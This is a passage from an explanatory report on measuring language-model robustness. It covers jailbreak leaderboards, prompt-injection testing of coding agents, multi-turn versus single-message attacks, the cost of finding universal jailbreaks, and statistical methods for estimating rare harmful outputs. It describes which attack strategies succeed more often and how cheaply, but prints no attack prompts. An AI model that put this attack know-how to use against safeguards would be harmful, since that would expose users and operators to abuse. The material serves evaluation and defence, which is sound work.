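Even with a complete list of attacks, evaluators would still have to decide how to sample from it. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. It tested 1,000 combinations drawn largely at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled from the same techniques. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

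| Model | Universal jailbreaks among random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's rate is about 26 times the random rate. Real attackers would achieve a rate somewhere between the two, because they don't pick at random from 100 million combinations, but few of them have the expert's experience. Nobody knows where in that range they fall.

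### Where test attacks come from

Testers have five main sources of attacks, each with its own bias.

| Source | How an attack gets in | What it over-represents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of real use | a filter, employee or user notices it | clumsy and well-known attacks | successful attacks that nobody noticed |
| Paid testers | a tester thinks of it during the contract | what the testers know and what the brief asks for | slow attacks and skills that the testers lack |
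| Public competitions | a participant submits it under the rules | the most active participants and tricks that score well | attackers who keep their methods to themselves |
| Automated attackers | a program writes it | the program's own style and the judge's mistakes | ideas that the program wouldn't produce |
| Fixed benchmarks | it once worked on some model | attacks that developers have had time to block | newer attacks and responses to new defences |

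Only logs contain real attackers, but someone has to find them among the other users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an analysis of real sessions with its coding agent. It covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, so it leaves out anything the pipeline missed.

Attackers can also hide their success from the user. In the Gray Swan competition mentioned earlier, participants had to hijack an agent without leaving the user any sign of it, and they succeeded against every model. If the same attacks happened in real use, the victims wouldn't know to report them.

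Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts in that competition, an average of nearly 600 each. Many were presumably variations on the same few ideas, so the success rate per attempt depends heavily on what the most active participants tried.

Paid testers can work towards goals the developer cares about, but their time is expensive. According to VentureBeat, more than 400 external testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, or about 12 hours each. A determined attacker may spend longer than that on a single goal.

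Anthropic also worked with the safety company Apollo Research to test auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had got through. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The second set is good evidence that Anthropic did more than block the attacks it had been shown. But Apollo wrote both sets, so the improvement may not extend to attackers who think differently, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic.

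Automated attacks can cover thousands of goals. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared several kinds of automated attacker on the same 7,826 harmful requests. This is the study mentioned earlier, which counted 1,315 harmful responses from Claude Opus 4.8.

| Kind of attack | Success against Opus 4.8 | Success against Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
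| Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| A search that uses the model's replies to choose the next prompt | 8.52% | 5.02% |

Of all attempts against Opus 4.8, including those using a second adaptive attack, 2.0% succeeded. Fixed disguises made up 70% of the attempts. Without them, the overall success rate would be 6.2%, so a tester can lower it by adding many old attacks.

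The results of an automated test also depend on the model that writes the attacks. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model, because the original was no longer the strongest available. The search succeeded 8.75% of the time. Fable 5.1 may be easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, or the newer model may be better at writing attacks.

Fixed benchmarks can be the most misleading source of adversarial inputs, because a developer can block every attack on the list without making the model much safer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. It tailored an attack to each defence, usually with a program that proposed prompts, scored the results and improved on the best ones. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. Two defences that try to keep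 the model focused on the user's instructions had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but both failed more than 95% of the time against the tailored attacks.

Nasr and colleagues used plenty of computing power and chose the attack most likely to beat each defence, so their 90% success rate doesn't predict how well an ordinary attacker would do. But it does show that the near-zero rates were not evidence of robustness. FAR.AI accounted for the same problem in its leaderboard. It expected developers to have patched the exact wording of published jailbreaks, so it rewrote them.

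### One message or many?

A customer who wants an undeserved voucher can ask for it outright or work towards it over a long conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models both ways for the technology company Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single messages, and they ran 6,986 attacks across all the models in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. Three of the results show how large the difference can be:

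| Model | Success with one message | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

The success rates of single-message and conversational attacks differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, but conversations didn't always work better. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted conversations better than single messages, and Nova Lite's rate was almost 35 points lower for conversations.

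Cisco sells security products, so it benefits if customers find such results alarming. An earlier Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), lists "the value of professional AI security solutions" among the points its findings should convey. The Nova results don't suit a simple sales pitch, but a replication by a tester with nothing to sell would still be useful. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product, so their rates don't describe deployed agents.

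The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations per model. Attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the effective sample size is probably smaller than 6,986.

A higher rate over several turns is also hard to interpret. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that the increase may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to change direction, or just more tries. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% with one turn and 86% with five, and attributes the increase to the attacker's ability to learn from the replies. But if every goal had a 35% chance on each try, five independent tries would succeed at least once 1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88% of the time without any learning. Goals vary in difficulty, so repetition alone would probably achieve less. A fair test would give the single-turn attacker five tries too, to measure the effect of repetition.

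*MultiBreak* comes closer to a fair comparison because it tests single messages and conversations on the same harmful goals, with one attempt per goal in each format. Conversations still succeeded more often. However, the single messages came from a different attack method, so some of the difference may reflect how well the prompts were written.

The shop needs both kinds of test because customers can talk to its agent for as long as they like, while someone who hides an instruction in a delivery note usually gets no reply to learn from.

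### How many independent tests are 720 runs?

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test for indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent runs would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario use the same planted text and the same task. If an agent resists once, it will probably resist the other nine times as well, so those runs add little information. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

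effective number of runs = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Effective number of runs | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | about 4% |

When no attacks succeed, the data can't be used to estimate the correlation *ρ*. In Anthropic's computer-use tests of Opus 5, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks came from a single scenario out of 14, which suggests that *ρ* can be high. The safer bound is therefore 4%.

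The planted attacks can work, since 5.83% of them succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's coding agent, and 19.03% succeeded when the agent had full access. But the test shows very little about what auto mode adds, because Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% even with permission checks switched off and no extra safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 runs, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent.

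Even the 4% bound assumes that the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks the agent will face. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that targeted testing of the same agent succeeded in late August 2026. This doesn't contradict the earlier result of zero, since neither bound covers attacks outside the set.

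Willison (2026) discussed a similar case, in which an agent kept its secrets through 6,000 attempts to extract them. He agreed that such attacks had become much harder, but still advised against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

### Attackers that adapt

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against attackers that probe the model, read its answers and adjust their strategy over several turns. An attack succeeds if a response could meaningfully help with a harmful request. If attackers get *n* attempts, the model passes only if all *n* fail.

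The pass rate is therefore 100% minus the at-least-one success rate, and OpenAI plots it against the attacker's budget. The curve starts at the pass rate for a single attempt and never rises. If it levels off, these attackers probably can't achieve the remaining goals. If it is still falling at the largest budget, an attacker with a larger budget would achieve more of them. Two models' curves can cross, so the model that is safer against one attempt may be less safe against 100.

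Astra did better than earlier models in this test. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of Astra's training and describes them as quite different from the ones used in training, so the result is better evidence of general robustness than Astra's 99.79% score against injections from GPT-Red, an attacker whose approach OpenAI also used in training. Still, the curve applies only to the attackers OpenAI built, and a more skilled one could lower it at every budget. The test also leaves out Astra's production safeguards, which should make real attacks harder.

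A reader can also choose a pass rate, such as 50%, and use the curve to find how many attempts it takes to push the model below that rate.

### Measuring effort

Testers can measure the effort behind a successful attack in attempts, hours or money. FAR.AI's comparison of five hours with ten minutes, mentioned earlier, uses time. An operator can compare the effort with what the attacker stands to gain. A fraudster wouldn't spend £50 to get a £5 voucher, but might spend it to get the shop's customer list, which could be worth far more.

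FAR.AI's leaderboard measures effort in dollars. Its test set contains 360 harmful requests, 72 in each field. Running all 1,500 combinations on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested them in three stages:

1. Try each combination on eight requests per field, and keep it for a field if it works on at least half.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests, again with a pass mark of half.
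3. Run those that remain on all 72 requests, and count a universal jailbreak if at least 75% succeed.

FAR.AI calculated its headline figure by dividing its spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Each jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the same method would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

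An attacker usually needs only one jailbreak, so FAR.AI also estimated the expected cost of finding the first. In outline,

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried per success.

FAR.AI assumes that the attacker screens each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and tests only the promising ones on 95 more. The total of 103 is enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%. Suppose an attempt costs five cents, 5% of candidates pass the screen and one candidate in 50 works reliably. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate, and finding a jailbreak costs 12.75 × 50 × $0.05, or about $32. Without the screen, it would cost 103 × 50 × $0.05, or about $258.

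These choices have a large effect on the published price. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the average cost per jailbreak, and the full report gives the other two figures:

| Definition of cost | Grok 4.5, cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Total spending ÷ jailbreaks found | $24 |
| Expected cost of the first, with screening | $206 |
| Expected cost of the first, without screening | $954 |

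The price of breaking the same model in the same field varies fortyfold, but the ranking of models is much steadier. In every field where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks by random search, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost more to break than Grok 4.5, with or without screening.

FAR.AI also raises its cost estimate when the successful jailbreaks resemble each other. It measures the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number used by either. If ten equally successful jailbreaks all overlap by 0.5 with each other, the correction counts them as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, distinct jailbreaks, which multiplies the estimated cost by 5.5. The same formula applies to repeated runs of one scenario. The adjustment is debatable because an attacker who draws candidates at random will find one of ten similar jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten different ones.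 Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten with one fix.

### What a search that finds nothing shows

The detailed estimates give the same lower bound, $14,200, for every combination of model and field in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. This includes biology on Grok 4.5, the weakest model overall. The figure therefore seems to reflect FAR.AI's search effort more than the strength of any particular model.

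Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations puts the upper bound on their share at about 0.3%. If the sample represented all 100 million combinations, up to about 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

The judge's errors may also have caused some universal jailbreaks to be missed. The judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread evenly, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, but they could still help explain why the random search found none in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI acknowledges that its test may have produced more jailbreaks than it counted.

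The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. FAR.AI says these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The adaptive search in Franco's study got harmful responses from Fable 5 on 5% of requests. This is compatible with the leaderboard's result, since the study covered a much wider range of harms and needed only one harmful response per request, not a jailbreak that worked across a whole field.

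FAR.AI also tested the models through direct chat requests, without tools, so its prices can't be used to estimate the cost of hijacking the shop's agent with a delivery note.

### Whose effort?

One objection to effort measures is that they depend on the testers. A good red-teamer with the right tools may need an hour for something that takes a beginner a month. FAR.AI's results support this objection, since its expert found 6 to 13 times as many universal jailbreaks as the random search, with half as many combinations. FAR.AI says its dollar figures assume an attacker who has its toolkit.

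Success rates depend just as much on the attacker's skill, as the gap between 6.3% and 77% for Grok 4.5 shows. An effort measure at least records part of what the attacker put in, which a success rate alone omits.

Comparisons between models may also hold when attackers differ in skill. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested in five fields, and ranking the ten combinations of model and field by attack success rate gave nearly the same order for random and expert attacks (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). But both sets of attacks used the same techniques, so both miss weaknesses that only other techniques would expose. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test can't show which of those two is harder to break.

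Estimates of the effort needed to find a jailbreak also go out of date. Once someone has found a jailbreak, anyone who reads about it can use it without repeating the search. FAR.AI says that the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks take about fifteen minutes to find with a web search. Better attacking models can reduce the effort further, so an estimate should include a date and a description of the tools used.

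Nasr and colleagues are sceptical for a different reason. They assume an attacker with ample resources, as security researchers usually do, and argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in 24 hours. This standard is right for help with weapons, where one well-funded attacker can cause a disaster, but too strict for the shop's vouchers, because the shop is safe enough if cheating costs more than it earns.

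Effort measures are therefore useful, as long as nobody assumes that every attacker would need the same effort. A successful attack shows that someone with the testers' skill and tools can break the agent with roughly that much effort, and others may need less. When testers find no successful attack, the measure shows only how much effort they put in.

The shop can show differences in skill by reporting each tester's result separately. Suppose five testers each have eight hours to extract the customer list. Three succeed, after one, three and seven hours, and two run out of time. The shop can't calculate the average time because it doesn't know how long the last two would have needed, but the median is seven hours. For something as valuable as the customer list, the shop should pay more attention to the tester who succeeded in one hour than to the median.

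## How can very rare failures be estimated?

A failure with a probability of one in a million per query would occur about once a day in a service that answers a million queries a day. ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (figure cited in Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*), so the same failure would occur there about 2,500 times a day. In the kitchenware shop's agent, which receives 100,000 messages a month, it would occur about once every ten months.

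Estimating a failure rate by plain sampling with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means about 100 million answers if one answer in a million fails. For a one-in-a-billion failure, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, put the number at about 100 billion. If a smaller sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. Researchers have therefore tried to use fewer answers, either by making failures more common in the sample and correcting for it, or by measuring more common failures and extrapolating to the rare ones.

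### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Suppose the shop's agent gives away a password in one reply out of a million. One unusual message in a million may make it do so every time, or every message may carry a one-in-a-million risk because the model picks its words partly at random. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but the first is more dangerous because an attacker who discovers the unusual message can use it whenever they like, whereas an attacker who relies on chance would have to send about a million messages.

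Most real failures combine the two. If *r*(*c*) is the probability that the agent fails on input *c*, then

overall failure rate = average of *r*(*c*) over the inputs that the agent receives.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the case where only the input is random. The models it tests always choose the most likely next word, so an input either triggers the target output or doesn't. The paper estimates the probability that an input from a stated distribution triggers that output, where this probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Some existing methods search for triggering inputs and estimate the probability as exactly zero if they find none, but a failed search isn't evidence that the model is safe.

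Their own method replaces one improbable event with a chain of more likely ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability that a modest sample can estimate. They tested the method only on models with one, two or four layers, which are far smaller than the models behind deployed agents.

Parulekar and Liu also show that the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. Suppose the true rate is one in a million, and one estimate is ten times too high and another ten times too low. Squared error penalises the high estimate 100 times as heavily as the low one. The Itakura–Saito loss, which earlier work used, penalises the low one about five times as heavily as the high one. Their method often did best when both errors were penalised about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do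 better when underestimates were penalised more. The shop would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a leaked password, so it might reasonably choose the older method.

### One request, 10,000 answers

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study how outputs vary when the input stays fixed. They gave five models the 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with no jailbreak added. For each request, they first generated one deterministic answer by choosing the most likely word at every step, then sampled 10,000 random answers.

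| Model | Requests with a harmful deterministic answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single answer per request makes the last four models look almost equally safe, but they differ greatly after 10,000.

Judging errors could account for some of the increase, since false alarms accumulate over 10,000 answers. Even if all of Olmo-3-7B's failures were false alarms, spread evenly over the requests, the judge's false positive rate on that model would be only about two in 100,000. But the rate may be higher on other models, so someone would have to read the flagged answers to find out how much of Llama-3.1-8B's 74% is real.

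Small changes in wording can also change the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million. For the rewrite with the highest estimate, it was 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, but sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the risk from customers who ask for the same thing in their own words.

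### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities by importance sampling. They sample from a substitute that fails much more often than the model they want to measure, then weight each failure to correct for this. Pinterest uses the same idea to estimate rule-breaking content, oversampling risky posts and giving them less weight.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the real model gives answer *x* to a particular request, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the substitute does. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the sum of *p*(*x*) × *h*(*x*) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

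Σ *p*(*x*) × *h*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [ *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) ] × *h*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over the substitute's answers, so *k* answers from the substitute give the estimate

(1/*k*) × Σ [ *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*) ] × *h*(*xᵢ*).

The ratio in brackets is the weight. A weight of 0.0005 means the real model is 2,000 times less likely than the substitute to give that answer.

Suppose 20% of the substitute's answers are failures, and those failures have an average weight of 0.0005. The real model's estimated failure probability is then 0.20 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. In 1,000 answers, the substitute would produce about 200 failures, while the real model would probably produce none.

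If every failure in this example had the same weight, 1,000 answers from the substitute would be as informative as 2.5 million from the real model. In practice, weights vary a lot, which makes the estimate less precise. Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling would have, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

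Their way of making the substitute requires access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The shop rents its model from a developer, so the developer can use the method but the shop can't. They tested it on single replies from models without a separate reasoning stage. Extending it to longer conversations would also require a simulated user to respond to each reply.

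### Failures that the substitute misses

The formula gives the right answer on average only if the substitute can produce every failure that the real model can. Even then, the estimate can be misleading if the substitute rarely produces some of those failures.

Suppose the shop's agent can reveal a password in two ways, by quoting it or by spelling it out letter by letter, each with a probability of one in 10,000. The total risk is 0.0002. The substitute quotes the password in 20% of its answers but spells it out in one of 100,000. A sample of 1,000 answers then has a 99% chance of containing no spelled-out password, in which case the estimate is about 0.0001, half the true risk. In the remaining 1% of samples, a single spelled-out password has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 0.01, 50 times the true risk. The estimate is correct on average, but almost every sample underestimates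 the risk.

Yang and colleagues warn that the sample may show no sign of this problem. The quoted passwords would all have similar weights, so the usual checks for unstable weights would not detect it.

One version of importance sampling was tested by its developers on failures whose true probability could be calculated, mainly whether a particular word or word fragment appears in the output. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation needed to train the substitute model it samples from. On the small model GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect a doubling. The 800-fold gain may not apply to harmful advice, because harmful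 advice is much harder to define than the presence of a word.

Liu and colleagues sample from the real model instead of a substitute, using a method called weighted ensemble sampling. It pauses the model partway through its answers, copies the unfinished answers that look most likely to become failures, and drops some of the others. Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look dangerous. The method could replace those two with 50 copies, with a weight of 0.0004 each, and keep 50 of the others, with a weight of 0.0196 each. The dangerous group still has a total weight of 0.02, but it now gets half the remaining computation.

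Liu and colleagues compared this method with the one from Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using five runs of 1,024 samples each. They took reference values from 10,000 plain samples.

| Kind of request | Reference | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

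Weighted ensemble sampling came closer in all three cases, but the comparison is weak evidence against importance sampling. Importance sampling is meant to draw from a substitute model that fails more often than the real one. On the disinformation request, only 2.34% of the importance samples were failures, slightly less than the real model's rate, so these results don't show what a better substitute would achieve. Failures this common also don't require a special method. Five runs of plain sampling would have found about 130 harmful answers to the disinformation request, for a standard error of about 9%, compared with the weighted ensemble's error of 14%.

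One test used a rarer failure, a toxic story with a probability of about one in 80,000. The best versions of weighted ensemble sampling were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but estimates still varied between runs by more than the probability itself.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting their samples, which raised the true rate from 0.004% to 0.029%. When they reused the old samples, importance sampling gave an estimate of 0.012%, less than half the new rate, because its substitute had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure. The weighted ensemble versions that used the model's internal state gave estimates of 0.029% to 0.030%. If the shop widens its definition of abuse to include demeaning hints, it can't safely reuse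 samples from a substitute designed to produce insults.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A test measures the risk of only the requests it includes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, try to predict how risky the worst untested requests will be.

One method starts with the elicitation probability of each test request, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be positive even if the model refused the request in the test, so a set of refusals still contains information about risk. The method then measures how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of requests increases.

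The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate, for example, the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It converts each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst of 10,000 or 100,000 requests.

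On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies log *p* by the same factor. In a simplified example with a factor of one half:

| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10% | forecast |

A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have produced no failures, yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 requests will cause a failure 10% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the measured probabilities. If the highest probability among 1,000 requests had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 would be about 1% instead of 10%.

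Besides the highest elicitation probability, Jones and colleagues forecast the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when each request is answered once. That chance can be high even if no single request is likely to cause a failure.

The forecasts were tested on up to 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. Each forecast used a test set of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

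Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because a program can calculate that without drawing samples. But a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Importance sampling could reduce the computation such tests need, and Angell and colleagues present their work partly as a way to supply the probabilities that Jones and colleagues had to approximate.

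The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test set. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of requests, but forecasting that far from 1,000 requests means extrapolating by a factor of at least a million, and nobody has tested whether the line stays straight over that range.

### From 100 attempts to 1,000

An attacker can also try the same goal many times. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (January 2026) use a test with far fewer than *N* attempts per goal to predict how many goals an attacker will achieve after *N* attempts at each. The success rate under best-of-*N* sampling is the at-least-one rate with *K* = *N*.

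A goal with success probability *p* per attempt remains unbroken after *N* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To find the share of all goals that remain unbroken, Feng and colleagues need to know how *p* varies between goals. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*:

density of *p* = *p*^(*α* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*β* − 1) / B(*α*, *β*),

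where B(*α*, *β*) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Multiplying this density by (1 − *p*)ᴺ only changes the second exponent, from *β* − 1 to *β* + *N* − 1. The result has the shape of another beta distribution, so its total is B(*α*, *β* + *N*), and

unbroken share = B(*α*, *β* + *N*) / B(*α*, *β*).

The same quantity can be written as a product with one factor for each attempt:

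*β*/(*α* + *β*) × (*β* + 1)/(*α* + *β* + 1) × … × (*β* + *N* − 1)/(*α* + *β* + *N* − 1).

Each factor is the chance that a goal still unbroken will survive the next attempt. The factors rise towards 1 because the easier goals are broken early, leaving the harder ones. For large *N*, the product is approximately a constant times *N*^(−*α*), a power law, so every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken goals by about 10^(−*α*).

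The constant drops out if the testers start from the unbroken share that they measured after *n* attempts:

unbroken share after *N* ≈ unbroken share after *n* × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

Suppose the shop tries each of 200 goals 100 times, 80 goals (40%) remain unbroken, and the success counts per goal give an estimate of *α* = 0.3. After 1,000 attempts per goal, the unbroken share should be about 0.40 × (100/1,000)^0.3 ≈ 20%, or 40 goals. The table compares this with two simpler assumptions.

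| Assumption | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goals are equally hard | 40% | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| Beta distribution with *α* = 0.3 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Goals that survived 100 attempts can't be broken | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Feng and colleagues compared the beta method with a baseline that sets *p* = 0 for any request with no observed successes, which is the assumption in the last row of the table. They tested three attacks on two models with two judges, using 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, the beta method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline.

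The average error looks small partly because many of the success rates were close to 100%, where errors tend to be small in percentage points. In one case, the prediction was 96.4% and the actual rate was 98.7%. The difference is only 2.3 points, but the predicted number of unbroken requests was nearly three times the actual number. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, and only two were too high.

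The paper explains *α* backwards. It says a small *α* means that risk rises quickly with more attempts, but under its formula a small *α* means that the unbroken share falls slowly. An operator who used this explanation to compare models would worry about the wrong one.

### Does attack success follow a power law?

After *N* attempts per goal, attackers have succeeded on most goals with *p* well above 1/*N* but few with *p* well below it. The share of goals not yet jailbroken is therefore roughly the share with *p* below 1/*N*, and how it falls as *N* grows depends on how many goals are extremely hard.

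For any single request, the chance that every jailbreak attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average of this chance over many requests follows a power law with exponent *b* only if the density of *p*, the probability that one attempt succeeds, is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero. The paper reports this distribution for several models but not for Llama 3 8B. Every request succeeded against that model within the available attempts, and the average fell faster than a power law.

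Assuming a beta distribution also means assuming a power law, because a beta distribution always has the necessary shape near zero. But 100 attempts per goal are too few to distinguish a goal with *p* = 1/10,000 from one with *p* = 1/1,000,000, since neither is likely to succeed even once.

Many researchers plot the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) objects that the points on such a plot aren't independent, because they come from the same attempts, and aren't equally precise. The early part of the curve may also have a different slope from the rest. For example, suppose the share of goals that attackers still haven't achieved after *k* attempts is 0.9/*k* + 0.1/*k*^0.1, because most goals are fairly easy and a few are very hard.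 This share falls from 100% after one attempt to 17% after ten. A straight line through those two points predicts 0.5% after 1,000 attempts, but the actual share is 5%.

Kazdan and colleagues also fit a beta distribution, but they make more of their attempts on the goals that have proved hardest. This makes sense for the shop too, because once half of the first ten attempts at a goal have succeeded, another 90 would add almost nothing to the forecast.

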